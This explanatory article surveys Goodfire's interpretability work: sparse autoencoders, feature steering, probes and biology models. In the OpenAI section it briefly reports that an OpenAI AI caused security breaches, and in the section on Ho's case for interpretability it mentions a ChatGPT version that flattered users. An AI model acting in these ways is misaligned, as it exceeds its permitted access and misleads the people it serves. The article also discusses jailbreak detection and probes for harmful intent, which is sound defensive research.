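# Goodfire's research blog: sparse autoencoders, feature steering and biology models

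## The company, its publications and how a sparse autoencoder works

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that researches interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and sells tools based on that research. A neural network produces its output from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded the company in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Ho, the chief executive, and Balsam, the chief technology officer, had worked together at the recruitment company RippleMatch. McGrath, the chief scientist, leads the research. He co-founded the interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and left Google in March 2024. Goodfire's *About Us* describes the company as a public benefit corporation, an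 American legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

The company's website has a research section and a blog, which Goodfire describes as a place for "company updates, partnerships, and product demos". The research posts describe methods and experiments. Goodfire publishes most of them itself, without needing an outside reviewer's approval, though some accompany papers. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, is an early and much-used example. McGrath conceived and led that work, and its suggested citation lists Goodfire as the journal.

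Goodfire's blog mixes research with marketing. Goodfire also used the Llama post to launch a demonstration product and invite readers to join a waiting list. Some other posts are solidly technical, such as a February 2026 article on collecting activations (the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input) from a trillion-parameter model. When Goodfire announced its collaboration with Mayo Clinic, the hospital group disclosed a financial interest in the technology. Goodfire has since moved its site from goodfire.ai to goodfire.com, so older citations use the old domain.

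### Funding and products

Lightspeed Venture Partners led Goodfire's $7 million seed round in August 2024. On 17 April 2025, Goodfire announced a further $50 million from investors including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its largest and latest known round, on 5 February 2026, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The valuation appears in Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), an interview with two Goodfire staff.

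Goodfire released Ember, its first commercial product, in December 2024 and billed it as the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability. Developers could send text to Goodfire's servers and inspect or change a language model's internals without running the model themselves. Contrary Research listed prices of $0.35 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Llama 3.1 8B and $1.90 for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. By April 2025 Goodfire was using the name Ember for a platform covering many kinds of model, and in February 2026 it marked the original autoencoder demo and API as deprecated.

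Goodfire's newer product, Silico, has a wider aim. *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on them.

### The OpenAI talks and the embedded researchers

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was investigating how its own AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, and OpenAI explored buying the startup for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published that November. The price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information also reported, in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, that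 Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Goodfire reportedly turned down a sale to OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. The two companies settled on a smaller arrangement, which OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI said it would host researchers from Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

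Goodfire will use its own platform to examine OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to help with alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's own researchers are the primary audience, although Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. Apollo, by contrast, will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. METR will set its own priorities within the access it has agreed. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability, but thought the Goodfire arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

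Outside researchers also criticised the programme as a whole. In September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The agreement is decent evidence that people who build frontier models think Goodfire's methods may help them. It is weaker as an independent check on OpenAI, because the main readers of the findings work there.

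### A seller of interpretability

Goodfire justifies its products by arguing that people have to use a technology to learn its strengths and weaknesses. McGrath's team made this argument in the Llama post, observing that most interpretability research had reached people only as papers or feature browsers. Goodfire therefore released a public demo, a chat window with the model's internals exposed beside it.

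Ho made the broader argument for interpretability in July 2025, in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. He compared AI development to writing software without a debugger. That April, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt beforehand that the model was "off", Ho wrote, but they had no tool for tracing that impression to a cause inside the model. He wanted to give developers such tools, and eventually a way to edit out the fault. Ho thought this feasible because researchers can read every number in a network and repeat any experiment as often as they can pay for it, which no biologist can do with a cell. He also expected many easy gains to remain because, by his estimate, the field had fewer than 150 full-time researchers. Goodfire now describes its goal as AI that can be "understood, debugged, and shaped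 like software".

Ho conceded that having full access to the numbers is not enough to understand what they mean. He wrote that success was "not guaranteed" and that nobody knew how much of a model's behaviour anyone would ever be able to explain.

Even so, a sceptic could discount Goodfire's results because the company has a reason to overstate them. Its valuation depends on customers and investors believing that model internals are readable and that reading them is profitable. The people who run the experiments also sell the tools, and they mostly publish without outside review. This doesn't show that any particular claim is false. Goodfire also reportedly refused $5 billion, which is hard to square with wanting only a quick profit, though it may have refused because it expects a higher price later. A better way to judge its claims is to compare what Goodfire promises at the top of a post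 with what it reports further down. The Llama post is a good place to try this because it also contains the company's fullest explanation of its basic tool, the sparse autoencoder.

### Superposition

Interpreting a neural network one neuron (hidden unit) at a time often works badly, because a single neuron may respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network has more concepts to store than it has neurons, so it represents them with overlapping sets of neurons.

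Suppose, for example, that a layer with two neurons must store three concepts. It could represent them as directions 120 degrees apart in the plane: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron helps represent all three concepts, so its value alone is hard to interpret. But if only one concept occurs at a time, the two neurons' values together identify it. The overlap causes little confusion as long as most concepts are absent most of the time.

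If real networks do this, the units worth reading are directions across many neurons, which sparse autoencoders are meant to find. McGrath's team wrote that this picture was "still largely an intuition", with little evidence outside toy models, the very small networks that researchers build to test an idea. Yet near the top of the same post, the company had announced that recent research had shown the view of neural networks as black boxes to be "incorrect". The team added that the success of sparse autoencoders offered some support for the hypothesis. That support can only be modest, because the training method rewards a sparse description of the activations whether or not the network itself works that way. The hypothesis was directly challenged in 2026.

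### Inside the autoencoder

Goodfire trained its autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. The activations came from the residual stream, which is the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In this model, the list has 4,096 numbers for every token. Here, x stands for that list.

The encoder turns x into a much longer list, h:

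h = ReLU(Wx + b)

W is a grid of learned weights, and b is a list of learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Each entry of h is one feature, and its value measures how strongly that feature is active on the token. The "expansion factor" is the ratio of features to inputs, so a factor of 8 would give 32,768 features for 4,096 inputs.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

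x̂ = Dh + c

D holds one direction for each feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value, adds up the results and adds the offsets c. In the two-neuron case, suppose an autoencoder has one feature for each of A, B and C. When A occurs alone, the autoencoder would receive (1, 0), measure 1 along A and −0.5 along the others, set the negatives to zero, and rebuild (1, 0) exactly. If A and B occur together, the same settings give each of them only half its strength, so the rebuilt activations are half their proper size. Real autoencoders also make such errors, so x̂ never exactly equals x.

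Training adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖h‖₁

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of all the feature values. Without it, a hidden list longer than the input could copy the input in many ways, most of them unreadable. Each active feature adds to the penalty, so training favors using few of them. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. A higher β leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

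The penalty is the same for two features at strength 0.5 as for one at strength 1, so it doesn't discourage duplicates. Goodfire often found near-duplicates, which it called "echo" features.

Goodfire's summary called this autoencoder "state-of-the-art", which was generous given that McGrath's team described their choices further down as "intentionally conservative". Their caution was reasonable. Newer designs scored better on some measures, but they seemed to produce features that were active suspiciously often, and investigating that would have delayed the release.

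McGrath's team settled on training the autoencoder on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Features from an autoencoder trained on ordinary web text were interesting but carried over less well to chat. The team suspected that many features that influence a chat model's behaviour are active on the special markers that structure a conversation, which web text lacks. Mixing several kinds of data gave a greater variety of features but also many more "dead" ones, which never activate.

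### Two measures of quality

During training, Goodfire tracked the average L0, the mean number of features with a value above zero on each token. If three tokens activate 40, 50 and 60 features, the average L0 is 50. Researchers commonly believe that a lower L0 goes with features that are easier to interpret, but the team pointed out that L0 measures only sparsity.

The other measure, fidelity, tests whether the rebuilt activations still do their job. Researchers replace the model's activations at layer 19 with the autoencoder's version and let the remaining layers run. They then look at the log-loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. Goodfire printed the formula as:

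fidelity = (loss with autoencoder − normal loss) / (loss with output zeroed − normal loss)

In a hypothetical example, the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the autoencoder inserted is 2.2, and the loss with its output set to zero is 12.0. Fidelity is then (2.2 − 2.0) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 0.2 / 10.0 = 0.02. Under the formula as printed, a lower value is better, despite the name. A value of 0 means that inserting the autoencoder did not harm the model's predictions, and 1 means that the autoencoder did no better than an output of zero. The more usual measure subtracts this result from 1, giving 0.98 here, which is the share of the loss that the autoencoder recovers.

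Such a score can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because zeroing a layer's activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. In the example, the score is 98%, but the rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability than before, which is a noticeable drop in ability.

### Automated labelling

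Training produces thousands of unnamed features. To label each one, Goodfire collected passages that activated it, sampling across the full range of activation strengths rather than only the strongest, and asked Claude what the passages had in common. Goodfire used Claude's answer as the label.

To check a label, the team gave it to a language model with two samples, one that activates the feature and a "distractor" that does not, and asked which one activates it. The label's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The test also weakly penalises features that respond to several unrelated things, because one short label will not fit them all. OpenAI researchers published an older method in 2023, in which a model uses a description of a neuron to predict how strongly it will respond to each token.

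A feature about cooking is easy to tell from a random distractor, so Goodfire added a harder version of the test. For each label, it found the ten labels closest in meaning and drew distractors from their features. The language model saw the description with four examples, one real and three distractors, and had to pick the real one, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. Goodfire ran the test ten times for each feature and concluded that its labels could separate even similar features.

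Goodfire's post promised "high-quality, human-readable labels", but the team also reported weaknesses in them. The labelling method worked poorly for many of the most influential features, because these are often active on punctuation or on the markers between turns in a chat. Claude tended to describe such a feature as being about the punctuation mark rather than the information about the conversation that the model had stored at that point. The distractor test may not catch this mistake, since a label like "active on full stops" can accurately predict where a feature is active without explaining what it does. McGrath's team suggested removing or strengthening each feature and labelling it by how the output changes.

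## Steering language models with features

Researchers can help label a feature by changing it and seeing what happens to the output. Changing features was also the first thing Goodfire tried to sell. In November 2024, Ho argued for it to software developers in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. Developers usually change a language model's behaviour by prompting it (writing instructions) or fine-tuning it (training it further on examples). Ho argued that prompts soon stop improving and that each edit can break something that used to work. Fine-tuning takes money, skill and a carefully chosen dataset, and the model may pick up accidental patterns from the data. With feature steering, a developer raises or lowers a feature's value while the model runs. Ho described this as "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning".

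Ho's most concrete argument was that a feature, unlike a prompt, can be adjusted continuously. A developer either tells a model to be concise or doesn't, but can set a conciseness feature to any strength. Ho charted how average response length changed with that strength. A company with ten kinds of customer could adjust features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts. It could also make a change conditional, such as offering bigger discounts when the model's internals indicated an angry customer. Ho presented steering as an addition to prompting and conceded that it cannot teach a model new facts.

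Ho overstates the contrast with prompting, since a prompt can ask for one sentence, fifty words or three paragraphs. He did not compare his conciseness feature with such prompts. His argument works better for images, where it is hard to describe in words exactly what should change and where. Goodfire later launched a tool for editing images this way in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*.

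### Changing one feature

If Goodfire simply put the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction into the model, every answer would suffer, even with no steering at all. Goodfire avoids this by keeping the error, ε, which is the difference between the original activations x and the rebuilt ones:

x = Dh + c + ε

To steer, the software changes one value in the feature list h. It then rebuilds the activations from the new list, h̃, and adds the same error back:

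x̃ = Dh̃ + c + ε

The remaining layers run on x̃ instead of x. If nobody changes a feature, x̃ equals x and the model behaves normally. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

x̃ − x = D(h̃ − h)

Only one entry of h has changed, so steering amounts to adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations.

In the earlier two-neuron example, A is the direction (1, 0) and B is (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose the activations are (1, 0.1). The autoencoder gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0, which reconstructs (1, 0) and leaves an error of (0, 0.1). Raising B from 0 to 2 adds (−1, 1.74), so the new activations are (0, 1.84). B is now strong, but the strength along A has dropped from 1 to 0. When features overlap, strongly increasing one can erase another. Most pairs of features overlap much less in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions, but this is one way strong steering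 could damage unrelated abilities.

Goodfire's demo let users set a feature anywhere between the highest value seen in the labelling data and the negative of that value. The encoder never produces negative values, but setting a negative value by hand pushes the activations away from the concept and can block it.

### Choosing what to change

A user who wants a different answer has to find the right feature among thousands. Goodfire's demo suggested candidates by gradient attribution. A gradient measures how much one number would change if another moved slightly. Before Llama picks its next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could produce. Goodfire calculated how sensitive this quantity was to each feature:

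logit of the predicted token − mean logit of all tokens

Subtracting the mean filters out features that raise the score of nearly every token. McGrath's team preferred logits to log-probabilities because a token's probability also rises when the scores of other tokens fall. The team found gradients of the log-probability confusing because they mixed features that promoted the token with features that suppressed others.

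The calculation gives one gradient for each feature at each token of the text so far. The software adds up each feature's gradients across the text and lists the features with the largest totals. The team found summing much more reliable than taking the maximum or showing each position separately.

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but steering usually makes a large one. Some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar did little or nothing. The team suspected that the model spreads some concepts over several layers. An autoencoder at layer 19 would then capture only part of such a concept, and later layers would compute the rest unaffected by the steering.

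Suppressing a behaviour was also harder than inducing it. Strengthening a single feature normally worked, even when it had near-duplicates, but preventing a behaviour often required setting several features to negative values. McGrath's team thought self-repair might explain this. Later layers may amplify a strengthened signal but restore a removed one. This is a problem for safety uses, many of which involve preventing a behaviour.

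### A pirate describes the Andromeda Galaxy

In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (December 2024), Goodfire tested how the effect of steering depends on its strength. The team asked Llama to describe the Andromeda Galaxy while raising a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how coherent it was and how much it sounded like a pirate.

At a strength of 0.4, a little pirate speech appeared. At about 0.5, the style shifted completely and the score Claude gave jumped. At 0.6, most facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1.0, many were wrong, with astronomical quantities converted to knots and to much more ordinary magnitudes. By 1.4, every factual claim was false, but Claude still gave a high score because it had not been asked to check the facts.

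Goodfire pointed out this flaw itself and suggested scoring factuality separately, but warned that automated scores might miss other problems and that people still needed to read the outputs. It did not know how steering damages a model's recall of facts. The example tested one feature with one question, so it cannot show how common the damage is. But it does weaken Ho's argument about continuous control, because the style changed almost like a switch even though the strength varied smoothly. Only a narrow range of strengths gave both a full pirate voice and mostly correct astronomy.

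Goodfire acknowledged that its autoencoders captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and early evidence suggested that making them bigger would not be enough to fix this. In Goodfire's experience, steering also worked best with narrow, very sparse autoencoders near the middle of the model, while detecting a property was likely to work better with wide ones nearer the beginning or end.

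### Ember and the released autoencoders

Finding a good feature and strength by hand is difficult in a 70-billion-parameter model, so Goodfire gave Ember an "Auto Steer" mode that chose both from a short description of the desired behaviour. Ember could also detect signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, and turn up a refusal feature in response. Goodfire said this made the model drastically more resistant to jailbreaks without affecting its performance, latency or cost. Steering only when a detector fires should do less harm to ordinary answers than steering all the time, if the detector rarely misfires.

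Goodfire released the autoencoders behind Ember on 10 January 2025 with the post *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The 8B model's autoencoder reads layer 19 and has an average of 91 active features per token, while the 70B model's reads layer 50 and averages 121. Goodfire had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score steered behaviours such as melancholy, anxiety and pirate speech from 0 to 10 on a range of prompts, but did not publish the scores with the release. It also removed features it considered harmful, which together with dead features made up about 30% of the 8B autoencoder and 3.5% of the 70B one.

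In April 2025 Goodfire moved on to DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter Chinese model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced the first two public autoencoders for a reasoning model, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics.

Goodfire usually steers from the first token of a response, but this failed on R1. Steering worked only when it began after the model had written an opening phrase like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces start with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspected that the phrase was so common in training that R1 effectively treats it as part of the prompt. Goodfire found some support for this in R1's activations: unusually strong activations, which normally occur at the start of a response, appeared near the end of the opening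 phrase instead.

R1 also reacted unusually to strong steering. As steering on a feature increases, most models become fixated on its concept and then incoherent. With some features, R1 first went back to its original behaviour and became incoherent only at higher strengths. Goodfire's working hypothesis was that large disturbances trigger the same kind of course correction that R1 makes when a line of reasoning fails. The company had not studied either effect systematically. If reasoning models do correct for steering in this way, using it to suppress dishonest answers will be harder than the Llama experiments suggested.

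Goodfire hoped that such tools might eventually strengthen particular reasoning skills on demand. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test in which the researchers strengthened each of three apparent reasoning features in Google's Gemma 3 12B and found no improvement. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The researchers cautioned that steering results are not a reliable test of whether a feature represents reasoning.

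### Features against prompts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the comparison missing from Ho's sales case. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and tried to make the models include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

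The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which punishes a bad result on any of them. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, while a single zero gives zero. Averaged over the layers, the main results were:

| Method | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.543 |
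| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The prompting score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while the feature steering score stayed at about 0.16 to 0.17. This is a bad sign for steering as a product, because prompting, its main competitor, seems to work better as models improve.

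Wu's team used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders, so the scores do not measure Goodfire's autoencoders. The team also acknowledged that its automatically generated feature labels were often shallow and partly responsible for the low scores. But when it used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly while steering did not, scoring 0.157. A feature that detects a concept well can still be poor at controlling it, which fits the tension Goodfire had noticed.

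These results were hard to reconcile with Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's popular 2024 demonstration in which strengthening a feature made Claude constantly mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers who tried to recreate it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Eiffel Tower got better results than AxBench had, but much worse results than with a prompt. On 400 instructions, steering one hand-picked feature scored 0.44 out of 2, while telling the model to mention the tower scored 1.67. Steering worked best at a strength of about half the typical size of the layer's activations. Much weaker steering had no visible effect, and much stronger steering produced strings like "E E E E E".

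The replication's results improved when the researchers held the feature at a fixed value instead of adding to it, and when they penalised repeated words. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once barely helped. The replication tested one concept on a different model, so it isn't directly comparable with the test of 500 concepts on Gemma, but prompting clearly outperformed steering in both.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) made a larger correction to AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels had made autoencoders look worse than they were. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", rather than asking a language model to describe each feature. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and matched it to the tag it predicted best.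 They also filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, which helped only modestly. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with up to 50 feature–tag pairs from each site, choosing a strength for each pair.

On several sites, steering now scored about as well as AxBench's figure for LoRA, but still below prompting. The comparison with LoRA favors steering, because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts, and the simpler Stack Exchange topics raised prompting's score too. On the rating for including the concept, the only one that depends on the label, features scored nearly as well as prompts. Much of AxBench's poor result was therefore probably due to choosing the wrong features. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that very sparse autoencoders steered little better than denser ones, contrary to Goodfire's experience.

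Even so, they did not recommend steering for products. They described it as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful to researchers checking what a feature does. The evidence supports that view. Steering can change behaviour, sometimes strikingly, but in these comparisons a developer who could write a prompt was better off doing so.

### Detecting personal data

Features can also serve as inputs to a probe, a simple classifier that detects some property of the text. Probing leaves the model's activations unchanged, so it avoids the damage from steering. It also has a different baseline for comparison, which is a probe that uses the raw activations without an autoencoder.

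In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a discouraging comparison. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts with harmful intent, then tested them on different datasets and on jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected features to have an advantage because a probe that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in its training data.

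Instead, linear probes on raw activations did better on unfamiliar prompts than probes on autoencoder features. The raw probes scored above 0.999 on a measure where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Probes using a single feature could not fit the training data well. Probes using about 20 features could, but they still did distinctly worse than the raw probes on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations were also worse than probes trained on the originals, so the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

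Features did help the team notice a flaw in the data, where only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing it helped the raw probes as well. Smith and colleagues said that in hindsight they were unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should win at this task. Still, this result and negative results from other groups persuaded them to give autoencoder research a lower priority. One of those negative results came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which covered many datasets. Features sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance.

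In October 2025, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* described a system for filtering names, addresses, phone numbers and emails out of messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The system runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model. An autoencoder turns the activations at layer 12 into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses them to label each token. For privacy reasons, the classifier had to learn from artificial messages and then work on real ones, in both English and Japanese.

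On real messages, probes on features found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, including more elaborate probes that combine information across tokens. This surprised Goodfire, given earlier research. Goodfire suggested that the shift from artificial to real data might be unusually large, that its autoencoder had fewer features than most, and that labelling single tokens might suit features better than judging whole prompts. The large share of Japanese text may also matter. Raw activations did better on English-only data from the training distribution.

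Goodfire also compared the feature probe with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that it fine-tuned for the task. The two tied at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, but DeBERTa did better when finding at least half of a piece was enough. Goodfire therefore advised against using probes in some contexts. In favor of probes, it argued that a company can keep adding new ones for other purposes at almost no extra cost and without retraining a model.

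In the post, asking Llama 3.1 8B directly to find personal data gave an F1 score of 51%, while a probe on the same model scored 96%. F1 combines the share of personal data that a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The probe was trained for this task and the prompted model was not, so the gain shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that an autoencoder is the best way to extract it. The probe was also 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, both of which had comparable accuracy. Goodfire noted that a probe on raw activations would save just as much.

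Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, written for customers, advertised "best-in-class recall", where recall is the share of personal data that the system finds. It left out the fine-tuned model that had tied with the probe on one measure of recall and beaten it on the other. It also raised the smallest cost saving from 10-fold to 15-fold. Rakuten did put the feature probes into production, which is evidence that they were good enough to use. But in February 2026, two Goodfire staff discussed with Latent.Space why features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and even personal data.

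### The withdrawal of the demo and API

Goodfire deprecated its original demo and API in February 2026. It announced this, without giving a reason, in a notice at the top of Ho's sales case and both Llama research posts. Researchers can still steer with its autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B through Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring features. Neuronpedia added the model (*Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*) and enabled steering on 22 November 2025.

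## Reading biology models

Prompting beat feature steering in the tests on language models, but nobody can give written instructions to a model that reads and writes only DNA. In February 2025, Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* applied sparse autoencoders to such a model, Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute. Evo 2 reads a string of bases, the chemical units written A, C, G and T, and predicts the next one.

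*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes versions of Evo 2 with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The larger one was trained on 9.3 trillion bases from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, and both can process up to a million bases at once. Seven Goodfire staff co-wrote the paper. The paper came out as a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026).

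Goodfire argued that interpretability matters more for a model like Evo 2 than for a chatbot. People can read a chatbot's output and ask for something else, but Evo 2 "only speaks nucleotide", a code that even experts struggle to read, so it cannot explain its output in words. Goodfire hoped that reading the model's features would reveal biology it had learned, and that steering them would give users control that prompting could not.

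This understates what researchers can do from the outside. Brixi and colleagues changed single bases near the start of genes and measured how much Evo 2's probability for the sequence fell. The drop was large when they changed the start codon, the three bases where a protein's instructions begin. Beyond the start codon, the size of the drop rose and fell every three bases, matching the three-base codons that specify a protein's building blocks. They also prompted Evo 2 with the beginning of a gene, which it completed accurately, and controlled some properties of its output by generating many candidates and keeping the best. Goodfire's argument is more convincing when nobody knows what to test for, because a list of features might suggest something to test.

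Goodfire reported only "early signs of life" in using steering to design new protein structures. It described steering Evo 2 as considerably more complex than steering a language model, and its post included no examples or success rates.

### BatchTopK on layer 26

The Evo 2 autoencoder has the same basic structure as the one for Llama, but it uses a different rule to decide which features stay active. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest feature values at each position and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK pools the values from a whole batch of positions and keeps k times as many values as there are positions, wherever they fall. With 4 positions and k = 2, the 8 largest values survive:

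| Position | Feature values | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 9, 8 | 9, 8, 7, 6 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 2 |

TopK discards the 7 and 6 at the first position but keeps two weak 1s elsewhere. BatchTopK can use more features where the sequence is complicated and fewer where it is simple. k directly sets the average number of active features, so developers don't have to tune a sparsity penalty.

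When training sparse autoencoders on Llama, Goodfire had avoided newer designs because some of their features were active suspiciously often. It saw no such features with Evo 2, so it switched to BatchTopK, one of the newer designs. BatchTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately than the older design. Goodfire also wrote that its features "appeared equally crisp", but this was an impression and not a measurement.

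The team trained the autoencoder on the 7-billion-parameter model, using a billion bases of complete genomes. Half came from prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) and half from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, such as animals, plants and fungi). Goodfire wanted to find features specific to one group as well as features shared by both. The autoencoder turns the 4,096 numbers at each position into 32,768 features.

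Goodfire chose layer 26 of Evo 2's 32 layers because it had the most interesting biological features on a first inspection. Goodfire suggested that useful patterns appear later in Evo 2 than in a language model because Evo 2 has only a few possible tokens, so it needs fewer layers to turn those patterns into a prediction. Choosing the layer this way makes sense for finding recognisable biology, but the features aren't a representative sample of what the whole model computes.

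### Starting from the concept

Claude could label Llama's features by reading the passages that activated them. That doesn't work for DNA sequences, so Brixi and colleagues start with a known concept and look for its feature, a method they call contrastive feature search. To find a feature for protein-coding DNA, they take stretches of genome in which biologists have marked the coding regions. They average each feature's value inside those regions, subtract its average outside them, and examine the features with the largest differences.

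Suppose one feature averages 5.0 in coding DNA and 4.9 elsewhere, while another averages 3.0 and 0.2. The differences are 0.1 and 2.8, so the search picks the second feature. The first is more active in coding DNA than the second, but it may respond to any bacterial DNA.

In the bacterium *E. coli*, the search found features for coding sequences, the gaps between genes, and transfer RNA (tRNA), a molecule that helps build proteins. It also found features for alpha-helices and beta-sheets, the coils and flat strands that proteins fold into. In human DNA, it found features for exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep when they process its RNA copy, and for introns, the parts they cut out. One feature was active on the first bases of an exon and another on the last base. A separate autoencoder trained only on eukaryotes had a feature that responded to mutations that disrupt the rest of a gene's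 code.

The human exon and intron features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. This shows that the features were not just responding to memorised human genes. It is a fairly easy test, though, because mammoth genes closely resemble those of living mammals.

To measure how well features matched annotations, Goodfire used the domain-F1 score, which comes from Simon and Zou's 2024 work on protein models. It combines two fractions:

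precision = active positions inside annotated regions / all active positions

recall = annotated regions containing an active position / all annotated regions

domain-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a stretch of DNA contains four tRNA genes of 75 bases each. A feature is active at 100 positions, 80 of them inside three of the genes and 20 outside. Precision is 80/100 = 0.80 and recall is 3/4 = 0.75, so domain-F1 is 1.2/1.55, or about 0.77. If recall were calculated over bases instead of genes, it would be 80/300, and the score would drop to 0.40.

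The score therefore does not penalize a feature for covering only part of each gene. A feature that responds only to a short pattern at the start of every tRNA gene would get a perfect 1.0. Goodfire cited the score in its post as evidence that many features were relevant, but did not give any values.

### Understanding or correlation

Goodfire's main example was a stretch of *E. coli* DNA containing several tRNA genes and the protein-coding gene *tufB*. The helix, sheet and tRNA features lined up with a structure from AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of molecules. Goodfire said this demonstrated Evo 2's "deep understanding" of how DNA affects the RNA and proteins made from it.

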